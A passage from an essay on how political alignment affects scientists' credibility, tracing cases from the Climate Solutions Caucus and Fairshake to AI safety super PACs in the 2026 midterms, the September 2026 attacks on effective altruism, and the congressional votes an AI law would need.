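The caucus lost so many Republicans because it attracted members from districts with many Democratic voters, where a reputation for caring about the climate helps a Republican most. Those districts change hands when Democrats do well. Democrats needed the seats for a majority, so they could hardly avoid trying to defeat their Republican partners. A group can lose its Democratic partners in a similar way. In 2010 the National Rifle Association endorsed dozens of House Democrats, mostly from conservative districts. Many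 of them lost that November, and the association now endorses almost no Democrats.

Equal membership also hid the parties' unequal support for climate policy. In July 2018 the House passed a resolution condemning a carbon tax as harmful to the economy. Only six Republicans voted against it, so most of the caucus's Republicans must have supported it or not voted. Climate campaigners accused them of using the caucus as cover. The caucus's defenders could answer that members were talking to each other for the first time in years and that Curbelo introduced a carbon tax bill that month, but very few of his Republican colleagues joined him.

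### Fairshake

The cryptocurrency industry balanced its political spending between the parties, rather than its membership. Fairshake, a super PAC funded mainly by Coinbase, Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, worked with two sister committees, one supporting Republicans and the other Democrats. The three groups spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. Political groups on both sides of the AI regulation debate have since copied this structure.

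The network supported candidates who favoured the industry's preferred rules, whatever their party. It spent about $10 million each on the Democratic Senate candidates Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona, and both won. It also spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic critic of the industry, in California's Senate primary. Nearly all the candidates it supported won, but many were running in safe seats and would have won without help.

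In June 2025 the Senate passed the industry's priority, a bill on digital coins tied to the dollar, by 68 votes to 30. Eighteen Democrats voted for it, including Slotkin and Gallego. Some may have supported the bill on its merits, and some may have feared that the industry would spend against them as it had against Porter.

Fairshake's largest single expense was about $40 million in Ohio to help the Republican Bernie Moreno defeat Sherrod Brown, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. Moreno's seat was one of four that gave Republicans control of the Senate. Democrats who lost their committee chairmanships had little reason to be consoled by the $20 million spent on the Democrats Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego. Even equal spending would not have been balanced, because a dollar in a race that decides control of a chamber helps a party more than a dollar in a safe seat.

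The network's advertisements rarely mentioned cryptocurrency, and it was not trying to make people trust the industry. In a Pew survey published shortly before the election, 63% of Americans had little or no confidence that the usual ways of investing in cryptocurrency were safe. Officeholders who hope for a group's money, or fear it will be spent against them, will listen to the group even if their voters distrust it. But scientists and safety researchers need legislators to believe them, and campaign money cannot make that happen.

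Balanced endorsements could lower trust among supporters of both parties. In Zhang's experiment, *Nature* lost far more trust in its knowledge among Trump supporters (0.85 standard deviations) than it gained among Biden supporters (0.11). If endorsing a Republican had the same effects with the parties reversed, everyone heard of both endorsements, and the effects simply added up, supporters of both parties would trust the journal less, by 0.74 standard deviations. Some people might instead take the pair as a sign of fairness, which Zhang did not test. But few voters would hear of both endorsements. A voter in Ohio saw advertisements for Moreno and none for Slotkin, so a group that was balanced nationally looked partisan there.

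### 314 Action

Shaughnessy Naughton, a chemist who had run for Congress as a Democrat, founded 314 Action in 2016 to recruit, train and fund scientists, engineers and doctors running for office as Democrats. In 2018 it supported several successful House candidates, including Kim Schrier, a paediatrician in Washington State, and Sean Casten, a biochemical engineer by training, in Illinois. They won suburban seats that Republicans had held, similar to those where the Climate Solutions Caucus was losing members.

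314 Action has a reasonable case. It is open about which party it supports, so nobody can accuse it of hiding a preference, and a scientist in Congress can write a bill as well as advise on one. If one party's leaders reject the findings of climate science, a group that backs both parties may have to support candidates who will vote against its goals.

The harm falls on scientists who never joined 314 Action. Republicans who learn that a group of scientists supports only Democrats may conclude that scientists have already made up their minds, as Press feared politicians would conclude about the National Academy. 314 Action's supporters would be little affected, because they are mostly Democrats and already trust scientists. Nobody has measured this harm, but it is probably smaller than the effect of *Nature*'s endorsement, since fewer people have heard of 314 Action. Still, Zhang's experiment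 gives no reason to expect it to be zero.

### Radical flanks

Some activists argue that an extreme faction helps its moderate allies by making them look reasonable. The sociologist Herbert Haines named this the radical flank effect in the 1980s. He found that moderate American civil rights organisations had received more outside money as radical groups grew in the 1960s. By the same reasoning, a coalition might welcome a partisan member, because legislators of the other party would prefer to work with the neutral ones.

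Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate one in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two online experiments, on animal rights and climate change, 2,772 people read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The moderate group's description stayed the same, while the other group's tactics or demands were either moderate or radical. When the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

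A British study found something similar outside the laboratory. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the disruption. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more conventional environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that had missed the news, so something else may have caused such a small change.

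In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests reduced support for the movements behind them. The radical flank effect therefore helps the moderates rather than the radicals, and perhaps only those moderates whom the audience can tell apart from the radicals.

The radical flank effect probably does not carry over to party loyalty. Someone who blocks a motorway makes a person with a petition look mild, because both are pressing for the same thing and one goes further. An endorsement instead links the whole cause, including the petitioner, to a party. The experiments also suggest that the effect would not carry over, because demands without radical tactics gave the moderates no benefit, and an endorsement is a legal, familiar act that shocks few people. Zhang also found that trust in other scientists fell among Trump supporters, whereas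 a radical flank effect would have raised it.

Zhang's result leaves the question open, though, because participants rated scientists in general rather than a named group that had declined to endorse anyone. A better test would describe a neutral organisation to supporters of one party and tell a random half of them that an allied organisation had endorsed the other party's candidate. It would need about 930 people in each half for a good chance of detecting a change as small as the spillover Zhang found on ratings of scientists' knowledge. If trust in the neutral organisation rose, a coalition could tolerate a partisan member that outsiders can clearly tell apart from the rest, but if trust fell, the neutral members would have good reason to keep the endorser off their joint letters.

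## AI safety groups and the two parties in 2025 and 2026

Groups that want stricter rules for advanced artificial intelligence tried several of these arrangements in the 2026 midterm elections. One network supported candidates of both parties through separate committees, a second group opposed four Republicans and one Democrat, and a third opposed only Republicans. In September, allies of President Trump attacked the movement that much of the field grew out of, mostly for reasons unrelated to those committees.

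### Whom outsiders group together

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm because people either misuse them or lose control of them. Nobody keeps a membership list, but outsiders commonly apply the label to six kinds of people and organisations.

| Part of the coalition | Examples | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Research and evaluation nonprofits | METR, Redwood Research | Test what AI models can do and study how to control them |
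| Advocacy groups | Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation | Lobby for AI laws |
| Funders | Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025 | Pay for much of the research and advocacy |
| A social movement | Effective altruism | Urges people to use evidence to do the most good |
| A company | Anthropic, which makes the Claude models | Sells AI and asks governments to regulate it |
| Individual donors | Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood | Give their own money to candidates and super PACs |

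An opponent can connect almost any of these groups to any other. Coefficient Giving distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who also invested in Anthropic. Its former head, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) recounts that the same philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and that Time magazine found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei identifies as an effective altruist.

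People disagree most about whether Anthropic belongs in the AI safety coalition. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) groups it with OpenAI in "Big AI", a small set of companies, executives and investors that had given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms to elect candidates who favor their policies. Some people who fear advanced AI also want more distance from the company. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and should let others lead. A Republican legislator may see Anthropic as the leader of the safety movement, while a campaign finance lawyer may see it as another corporation buying influence.

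### From a philanthropic cause to a presidential order

Effective altruism began in 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. The movement first focused on causes such as malaria and farm animal welfare. Some members came to think that preventing catastrophes mattered more, because a catastrophe could also harm everyone who might live later, and AI became one of their main concerns.

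The movement's first big venture into elections went badly. In 2022, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, then the movement's most famous donor, spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an AI policy researcher who lost a Democratic primary in Oregon. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed that November, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal it and accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

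Biden's adoption of AI safety may itself have turned Republicans against it. That would fit Merkley and Stecula's finding that cues from Democratic leaders came before Republican scepticism about climate change. The Republican platform attacked the executive order on AI mainly as Biden's. But AI investors had their own reasons to oppose the order, and Trump's officials usually argue instead that safety rules would let China overtake the United States.

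Not all Republicans in Congress followed Trump. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from the Republican tax bill, and Trump later tried to restrain the states by executive order instead. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems for government testing. Biden's order therefore explains the position of Trump and his advisers better than it explains the party's.

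### Who paid for the campaigns

The AI industry organised first. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Leading the Future network started in August 2025 with around $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors. The network supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Like the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake, it has one committee for each party.

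Public First copied the structure to argue for stronger safeguards. Former congressmen Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, lead it. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) describes its parent, Public First Action, as a bipartisan social welfare group tied to three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First PAC serves both.

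Public First Action does not have to name its donors. Anthropic disclosed a $20 million gift in early 2026, and *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts its total at $40 million. That guide to AI politics comes from the Higher Ground Institute, a progressive organisation, so it describes the other factions from one faction's point of view.

*I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, objects that Anthropic restricted the first $20 million to public education, so the group could not spend it on elections. Even if that is true, outsiders will still see an Anthropic-funded network. Money for education can also free other donors' money for campaigning, and outsiders cannot check whether it did because the other donors are secret.

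The records of Defending Our Values reveal little about who funds it. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) lists $8.41 million in receipts up to the end of September, about 98% of it from Public First Action and its sister committee. The largest named individual donor is Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who gave $100,000. A reporter could easily connect Anthropic's staff with a Republican campaign committee, though nobody outside could trace most of the money to a person.

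### How much they spent

By 6 November, AI super PACs had spent $72.3 million, according to a tracker run by Transformer, a news site about AI. Groups that favour stronger rules spent $44.4 million of this, about 60% more than the $27.9 million spent by the industry's side. The tracker takes its figures directly from the Federal Election Commission and updates them every six hours, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, receives money from Coefficient Giving, but anyone can check the figures against the federal records.

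Other counts differ because they include different things. Stan reports $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, using a tracker run by the writer Molly White. That roughly agrees with White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), which counts $250 million for cryptocurrency and AI together, $170 million of it from cryptocurrency, leaving about $80 million from AI. In mid-October, Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) reported $48 million from safety groups and individual donors. That is more than the tracker's later figure for safety groups, probably because it includes personal gifts.

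Some of those individual donors balanced their giving without any organisation telling them to. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, gave to Democrats and Republicans who seemed open to taking AI risks seriously. He feared that the AI industry's money would frighten candidates into silence, as he thought cryptocurrency money had in 2024. Other donors told Curi that they shared this fear and that it mattered more to them than party.

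It is harder to say whether Public First treated the parties equally. In the spring, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), Public First's bipartisan committee had sent $740,000 to the Democratic arm and $300,000 to the Republican one. By June, the Republican arm had received $5.1 million and the Democratic arm $2.9 million, according to White's newsletter, Citation Needed. By 1 December, the Republican arm had spent $7.88 million on campaigning.

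The network's largest single effort was for a Democrat, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. He ran in the June primary for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. An NPR report on the eve of the vote, carried by WYSU (2026), put the two sides' combined spending at just over $15 million, so Stan's figure for Public First may be too high. If it is right, the network spent about twice as much on Bores as on all the Republicans whom Defending Our Values supported. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

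A network that supports both parties has to praise each of them. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm told voters in Utah that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while an advertisement in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Koltai found the advertisements in Google's public archive, where any opponent can compare them, a risk that Public First's two arms also face.

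### Groups that mostly opposed Republicans

Gage separates the Public First network from two groups she calls AI populists, which think the main problem is who controls AI. Tomorrow Together is led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy. All six candidates it opposed in the general election were Republicans. It spent $2.5 million on ads against Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to Gold (2026), *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*.

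Guardrails Alliance, funded in part by AI company employees and two education unions, opposed candidates the AI industry supported. Its first general-election spending was $1.2 million against Republicans Aaron Flint of Montana and Jay Feely of Arizona and Democratic Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). It later opposed Husted and another Republican, Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina.

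By choosing Gomez, the group lost some goodwill among Democrats, who warned that attacking Democratic candidates could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI. But the choice is weak evidence of neutrality, because Gomez's opponent was a democratic socialist and a Republican could read the campaign as a fight over how far left a safe seat should be. The group's director, Shaunna Thomas, also told Axios that Republican leaders were on the wrong side of public opinion and that this was "a very important place for Democrats to be stepping into — boldly."

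The group may not have chosen its targets by party. If the industry supports more Republicans than Democrats in close races, a group that opposes every candidate the industry funds will oppose more Republicans. Leading the Future had supported more than 25 Republicans and more than 15 Democrats by October. But most voters saw only the advertisement in their own district, and the director's remark gave Republicans a reason to assume that the group was targeting their party.

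### What the results show

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and gained more than 40 House seats. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits part of their success to anger over AI data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. The table lists only the results Gage names, so it leaves out many safe seats.

| Network | Whom it supported or opposed | What happened |
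|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Supported candidates of both parties | Lost three competitive races with Republicans, won mainly safe seats |
| Public First | Supported candidates of both parties | Its four Democrats won, and one of its five Republicans did |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed four Republicans and one Democrat | All five lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed six Republicans | All six lost |

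Gage counts eleven defeats for the last two groups' targets, but that includes Husted twice because both groups opposed him. They opposed ten people in total, nine of them Republicans. Gage also warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of a Democratic wave.

Figures for the parties' own groups support her caution. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) estimates that 91% and 100% of general-election spending by the two main Democratic groups in Congress helped the winner, compared with 3% and 4% for their Republican counterparts. If AI had never come up, the Democrats Public First supported would probably still have won, and most of the Republicans it supported would probably still have lost.

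The wave also spoiled the test Guardrails Alliance had set itself. Before the election, Thomas said the test was whether candidates who took the industry's money lost, and whether people saw the money as a central reason. The candidates did lose, but so did most Republicans in close races who had taken none. In Florida, Leading the Future and Public First supported opposing candidates, and Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat with the industry's support, won.

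Both camps said they were satisfied. Carson, of Public First, said "We showed our might", and Leading the Future promised to return in 2028. An officeholder who reads the table without accounting for the wave may conclude that opposing AI rules is dangerous, which would help the safety groups. A Republican may also notice that four of five colleagues lost despite support from the safety camp.

### The attacks of September 2026

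In mid-September Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with him within days. Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax and wrote of "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. His officials directed their criticism at effective altruism. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that organisations linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose push for tougher regulation could make the United States less competitive.

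A week later, a memo about effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House. He wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and valued "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for animal welfare. He named Dario Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and called the Amodei family's ties to the movement's philanthropy "The Anthropic knot".

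Anthropic had already been trying to distance itself from the movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, and her brother has said in interviews that he is not a member. Such denials work poorly when the ties are on record, because they give reporters a reason to look up who funded the company at the start.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also came under attack that month, from the New York Post among others. Amodei has proposed that outside evaluators like METR should check Anthropic's models. On 14 September Bass (2026), a commentator on X, argued that METR could not be independent because its funders, and therefore METR itself, would suffer if Anthropic failed. According to Bass, Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures, and these grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about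 16 months.

Bass exaggerates when he writes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". Even on his account, the money would come from a shareholder's foundation, not the company. In 2025 METR said it took no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though some had given it free access and computing credits. Bass offers no independent check of his figures. The general question about funding is still reasonable, as it was when critics asked about paediatricians' partnerships with vaccine makers. METR could answer it by publishing what share of its budget comes from anyone who holds Anthropic stock.

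Not all the critics were Trump's allies. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) criticised a young researcher who had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that more than a hundred million people reportedly saw. Goertzel thought the young researcher's fear was sincere but argued that an organised network had managed the publicity. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Axios that what effective altruists say about AI safety was "bullshit".

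### Which links the critics used

| Link | Target | Was it a partisan act? |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to build effective altruism's network | Dario and Daniela Amodei | No |
| Daniela Amodei's marriage to a former head of the movement's main funder | Anthropic | No |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Effective altruism | No, critics cited his fraud and not his donations |
| Former Biden officials and Democrats on the staff | Anthropic | No, but it told Republicans which side the staff came from |
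| Dario Amodei's politics | Anthropic | Partly |
| Anthropic shares in a funder's foundation | METR | No |
| Warnings about AI shortly before an election | The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI | No |

Axios reported that Trump's allies found Amodei an easy target partly because of his politics. Press reports in 2025 described a Facebook post from before the 2024 election in which he urged friends to vote for Harris and compared Trump to a feudal warlord. Anthropic's hiring was weaker evidence of partisanship than the post. In 2025 the company hired several former Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, who had directed the government's AI safety institute. The White House and its allies thought it employed too many "Biden-era liberals".

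Anthropic's political money seems to have played a small part. Axios does not report any mention of Public First in the memo, although Anthropic had announced its first gift to the group seven months earlier. The author may have left it out because Public First also spent millions on Republicans, or because attacking political donations would have been awkward while AI investors were funding Trump's side of the argument. The gift could have made the White House more hostile without appearing in any document.

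Sacks made the accusation about timing, writing that if the companies did not slow down by themselves, people would know their appeal was a bid for favourable regulation "or an election-season psyop". The National Academies faced a similar charge over the timing of their climate study. Organisations that warn of a danger do not choose when it appears, so they can hardly wait for a quiet political season.

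Effective altruism is also vulnerable because of its members' political views, which no rule on endorsements would change. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey by the movement's forum in which 70% of members placed themselves on the left. Some members have also argued for open borders. Opponents can quote these views against an AI researcher who has never expressed them. Even if Amodei had kept his opinion of Trump to himself, the memo's author could still have made nearly all the same arguments.

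### Voters have not divided over the danger

*Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) summarises a Politico poll published on 16 September, which has the best figures by party. Of all respondents, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Among both Trump voters and Harris voters, 17% thought AI was almost certain to do so. If the poll included about 800 people from each group, sampling error could hide a difference of up to 4 points, which is much smaller than the 54-point gap between the parties over the cause of global warming.

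Pew Research Center had found the same agreement a year earlier, in 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. But 54% of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well, compared with 36% of Democrats. That gap probably reflects opinions of the Republican president more than opinions of AI, and it could reverse under a Democrat.

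Voters also took the companies' warnings more seriously than the administration did. In another poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, 60% of voters and 65% of swing voters thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". The same share of voters wanted the United States to slow down for safety even if China got ahead. A 60% share is hard to reach without many Republicans, though these figures are not broken down by party.

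Local votes on data centres were even more one-sided, with voters going against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. These measures concern electricity bills, noise and land as much as safety, so the results show distrust of the companies' projects but not agreement with METR.

AI ranked 22nd among voters' concerns in September, roughly level with crime. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote, but people readily agree that something matters when a pollster asks about it by name. Voters may still adopt their party's position on an issue they rank low, because few have thought about it enough to resist.

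The attacks came too late for these polls to measure their effect. Politico published its figures two days after Trump's most widely reported remarks. Forlini says worry about AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign, but it could have fallen among Republicans even as it rose overall. The polls also measured opinions of AI and its makers, not of effective altruism or METR. As in Zhang's experiment, trust in the source could fall without changing belief in the claim, so Republicans could still fear AI but stop believing the people who study it.

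### Officeholders have begun to

Democratic candidates made AI a campaign issue in 2026. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements on holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and calls the result "our victory", so it has reason to exaggerate the message's importance. Its count also includes advertisements about data centres and Trump's wealthy donors, not only those about AI's dangers. But many of the advertisements linked the issue to a party. One attacked Buckhout for receiving support from an AI super PAC.

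Some Republicans tried to avoid being on the other side of the issue. Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, said "we must slow down development of AI", and Senator Susan Collins of Maine called for balancing AI's promise against its risks. In Colorado, a PAC funded by Trump attacked a Democrat for supporting data centres. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, urged his party to give the issue more attention, and Barack Obama and Bernie Sanders urged Democrats to do the same.

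Rogers and Collins both lost, as did most of the Republicans Public First had supported. The Climate Solutions Caucus also lost many of its Republicans in competitive seats in the 2018 election. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska kept his seat, but both Public First and the cryptocurrency industry had supported him, so his victory does not show that he owes the safety groups anything.

Democrats are divided too. Leading the Future supported more than 15 of them, including Moskowitz, and the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus defended Gomez against Guardrails Alliance. Several Democrats in the new Congress therefore have the industry's support, while many have campaigned against the industry.

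Democrats lead two of the three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI that Transformer described on 4 December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft and has one Republican backer. None of the three had become law by then.

That is a narrower base of support than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had in 2025, when one senator from each party introduced it, or than the vote to keep state AI laws had, with 99 senators in favor. The comparison exaggerates the change, because it is easier for a senator to vote to leave states alone than to support a new federal regulator. Republican sponsors may also be waiting for the new Congress in January. Voters in the two parties still describe the danger in nearly the same terms, but their leaders now disagree about whether it exists.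 Leading the Future has pointed out that any AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, more than the Democrats have, so the sponsors need Republicans who are willing to contradict the president.

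## Choose between cross-party credibility and alliance with one party: AI safety organisations

An AI safety organisation can seek Republican support by staying out of elections and working with both parties. It can also side with the Democrats, who have just won large majorities, and help them write the strongest law Congress will pass. Or the coalition can divide the work, with some members campaigning while others keep the trust of both parties. How effective each approach would be depends partly on how many Republican votes a law needs.

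### The votes an AI law needs

Democrats will have 56 Senate seats from January, counting two senators who caucus with them (Hanson 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). They had won 260 House seats by 4 December, with two races still undecided (Lee 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). Most bills need 60 senators to end debate and reach a final vote. A vetoed bill becomes law only if each chamber passes it again by a two-thirds vote.

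| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of that chamber's Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260–262 | None | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260–262 | 28–30 | 16–17% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |

The table assumes that every Democrat votes yes. On an ordinary bill, House leaders could lose 42 Democrats and still win. In a vote to override a veto, a Republican has to replace each Democrat who votes no. If 15 House Democrats sided with the AI industry, the sponsors would need 43 to 45 Republicans, about a quarter of the House Republicans.

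A Senate majority could abolish the 60-vote rule and pass a bill with no Republican votes, but the president could still veto it. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, names the veto as a limit on the new majority. Until January 2029, an AI law therefore needs either President Trump's signature or the votes of about 40 Republicans in Congress to override his veto.

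### The case for staying nonpartisan

When power changes hands, a party that has come to oppose a cause can undo what its rivals did, as Trump did with Biden's AI order. The 2022 climate law passed without a Republican vote, and in 2025 a Republican Congress ended or shortened many of its tax credits. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 also passed without Republican votes, but it survived a 2017 repeal attempt by one vote in the Senate. Millions of people knew that repeal would take away their health insurance. A law that prevents an AI catastrophe has no such defenders, because nobody can point to the disaster it stopped.

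The 60-vote rule would protect a safety law from repeal, but a hostile administration could still neglect it. All three bills now before Congress would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose head the president appoints. Most measures in one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would start only after 18 months (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). If it became law in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, four months before the next president takes office. Even if Democrats write the rules, the next administration, which nobody can predict, would run them almost from the start.

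Allies in both parties also protect a group from attack. In *The Devil You Know*, written before the midterms, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht asked why Trump's technology advisers attacked safety advocates more than they attacked the populists, who disliked technology more. Leicht's answer was that the Republican party had "no AI safety senators", so attacking safety advocates offended no powerful Republican, whereas dismissing worries about jobs or children would have. Leicht urged the advisers and safety advocates to make a deal that combined frontier safety rules with a national law overriding state laws, and warned that if the advisers lost power, populists with a weaker grasp of the technology would probably replace them.

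Some Republicans now want their party to win on AI safety. Two days after the election, Trump's first press secretary, Sean Spicer, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that the party had lost ground on AI safety and could recover by 2028 if it wrote Trump's AI accord into law (Spicer, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues' summary of his op-ed, Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas wants Republicans to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Celeste Maloy of Utah is a sponsor of the draft SAFE AI Act.

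The White House's task force on superintelligence, the SI Force, has also told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues think that Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a model's release, would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A Republican senator could therefore vote for much of it and tell voters that he was making Trump's policy permanent. A group that had spent the autumn trying to defeat his colleagues would be poorly placed to suggest this to him.

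The objection is that the nonpartisan route has been slow and has a price. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The history of one bill shows the price:

- **June 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
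- **July 2026:** Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with five cosponsors, including Trahan. It set uniform national standards in order to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
- **December 2026:** Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws alone. Obernolte is not formally on it, though the two are still talking.

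One bill isn't enough to establish why Obernolte held back, but his support seems to have depended partly on overriding state laws. A safety group that insists on a Republican sponsor may have to give up state laws such as New York's RAISE Act to get one.

### The case for siding with the Democrats

The health and climate laws probably would not have passed if their supporters had waited for Republican votes. Both parties can easily ignore an idea they like, but a party that has campaigned on an issue has a reason to spend time on it.

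Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, gives the most detailed version of this argument, written the morning after the election. Hashim argues that large majorities reduce the Democrats' need to compromise, and that the four Republican senators they need should be easier to find because a crushing defeat makes Republicans more willing to defy Trump. Hashim also expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's super PACs, and AI companies to soften their opposition because they expect a Democratic president in 2028. Trump, who hates losing, might replace his advisers and sign a bill. Hashim expects a law stronger than the original FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027.

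Part of the forecast has held up. A month later, all three main bills would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. But according to Hashim, a law still depends on four Republican senators and a Republican president, so safety groups that side with the Democrats would need some Republicans to listen to them, or at least to fear the voters.

The other argument for this course is that a reputation for neutrality brings its benefits over decades, while many people who work on AI safety expect the most dangerous systems within a few years. If they are right, a strong law that lasts until 2029 may be better than a weaker one that lasts until 2049. But a law passed in 2027 also has to work under the next president, who could be in office when those systems arrive.

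Democrats may prove less committed than their victory speeches suggest. In August, the Axios article *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) complained that the party was giving almost no direction on AI. Futurism relayed a Financial Times report that party strategists had advised candidates not to antagonise pro-AI groups with more than $300 million to spend. The election results have since changed the party's incentives, but the industry can spend again in 2028.

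A mandate may also produce no legislation. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a warning by the technology journalist Casey Newton, who recalls that years of debate about social media after 2016 never led Congress to regulate it meaningfully. Politicians of both parties had complained about the platforms, so Newton's example is also evidence that agreement between the parties is not enough.

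A group that can't credibly threaten to leave a party loses its bargaining power. The political scientist Paul Frymer called this "electoral capture" and argued in 1999 that Democrats neglected Black voters because Republicans were not competing for them. AI safety groups are far smaller and would be easier to neglect.

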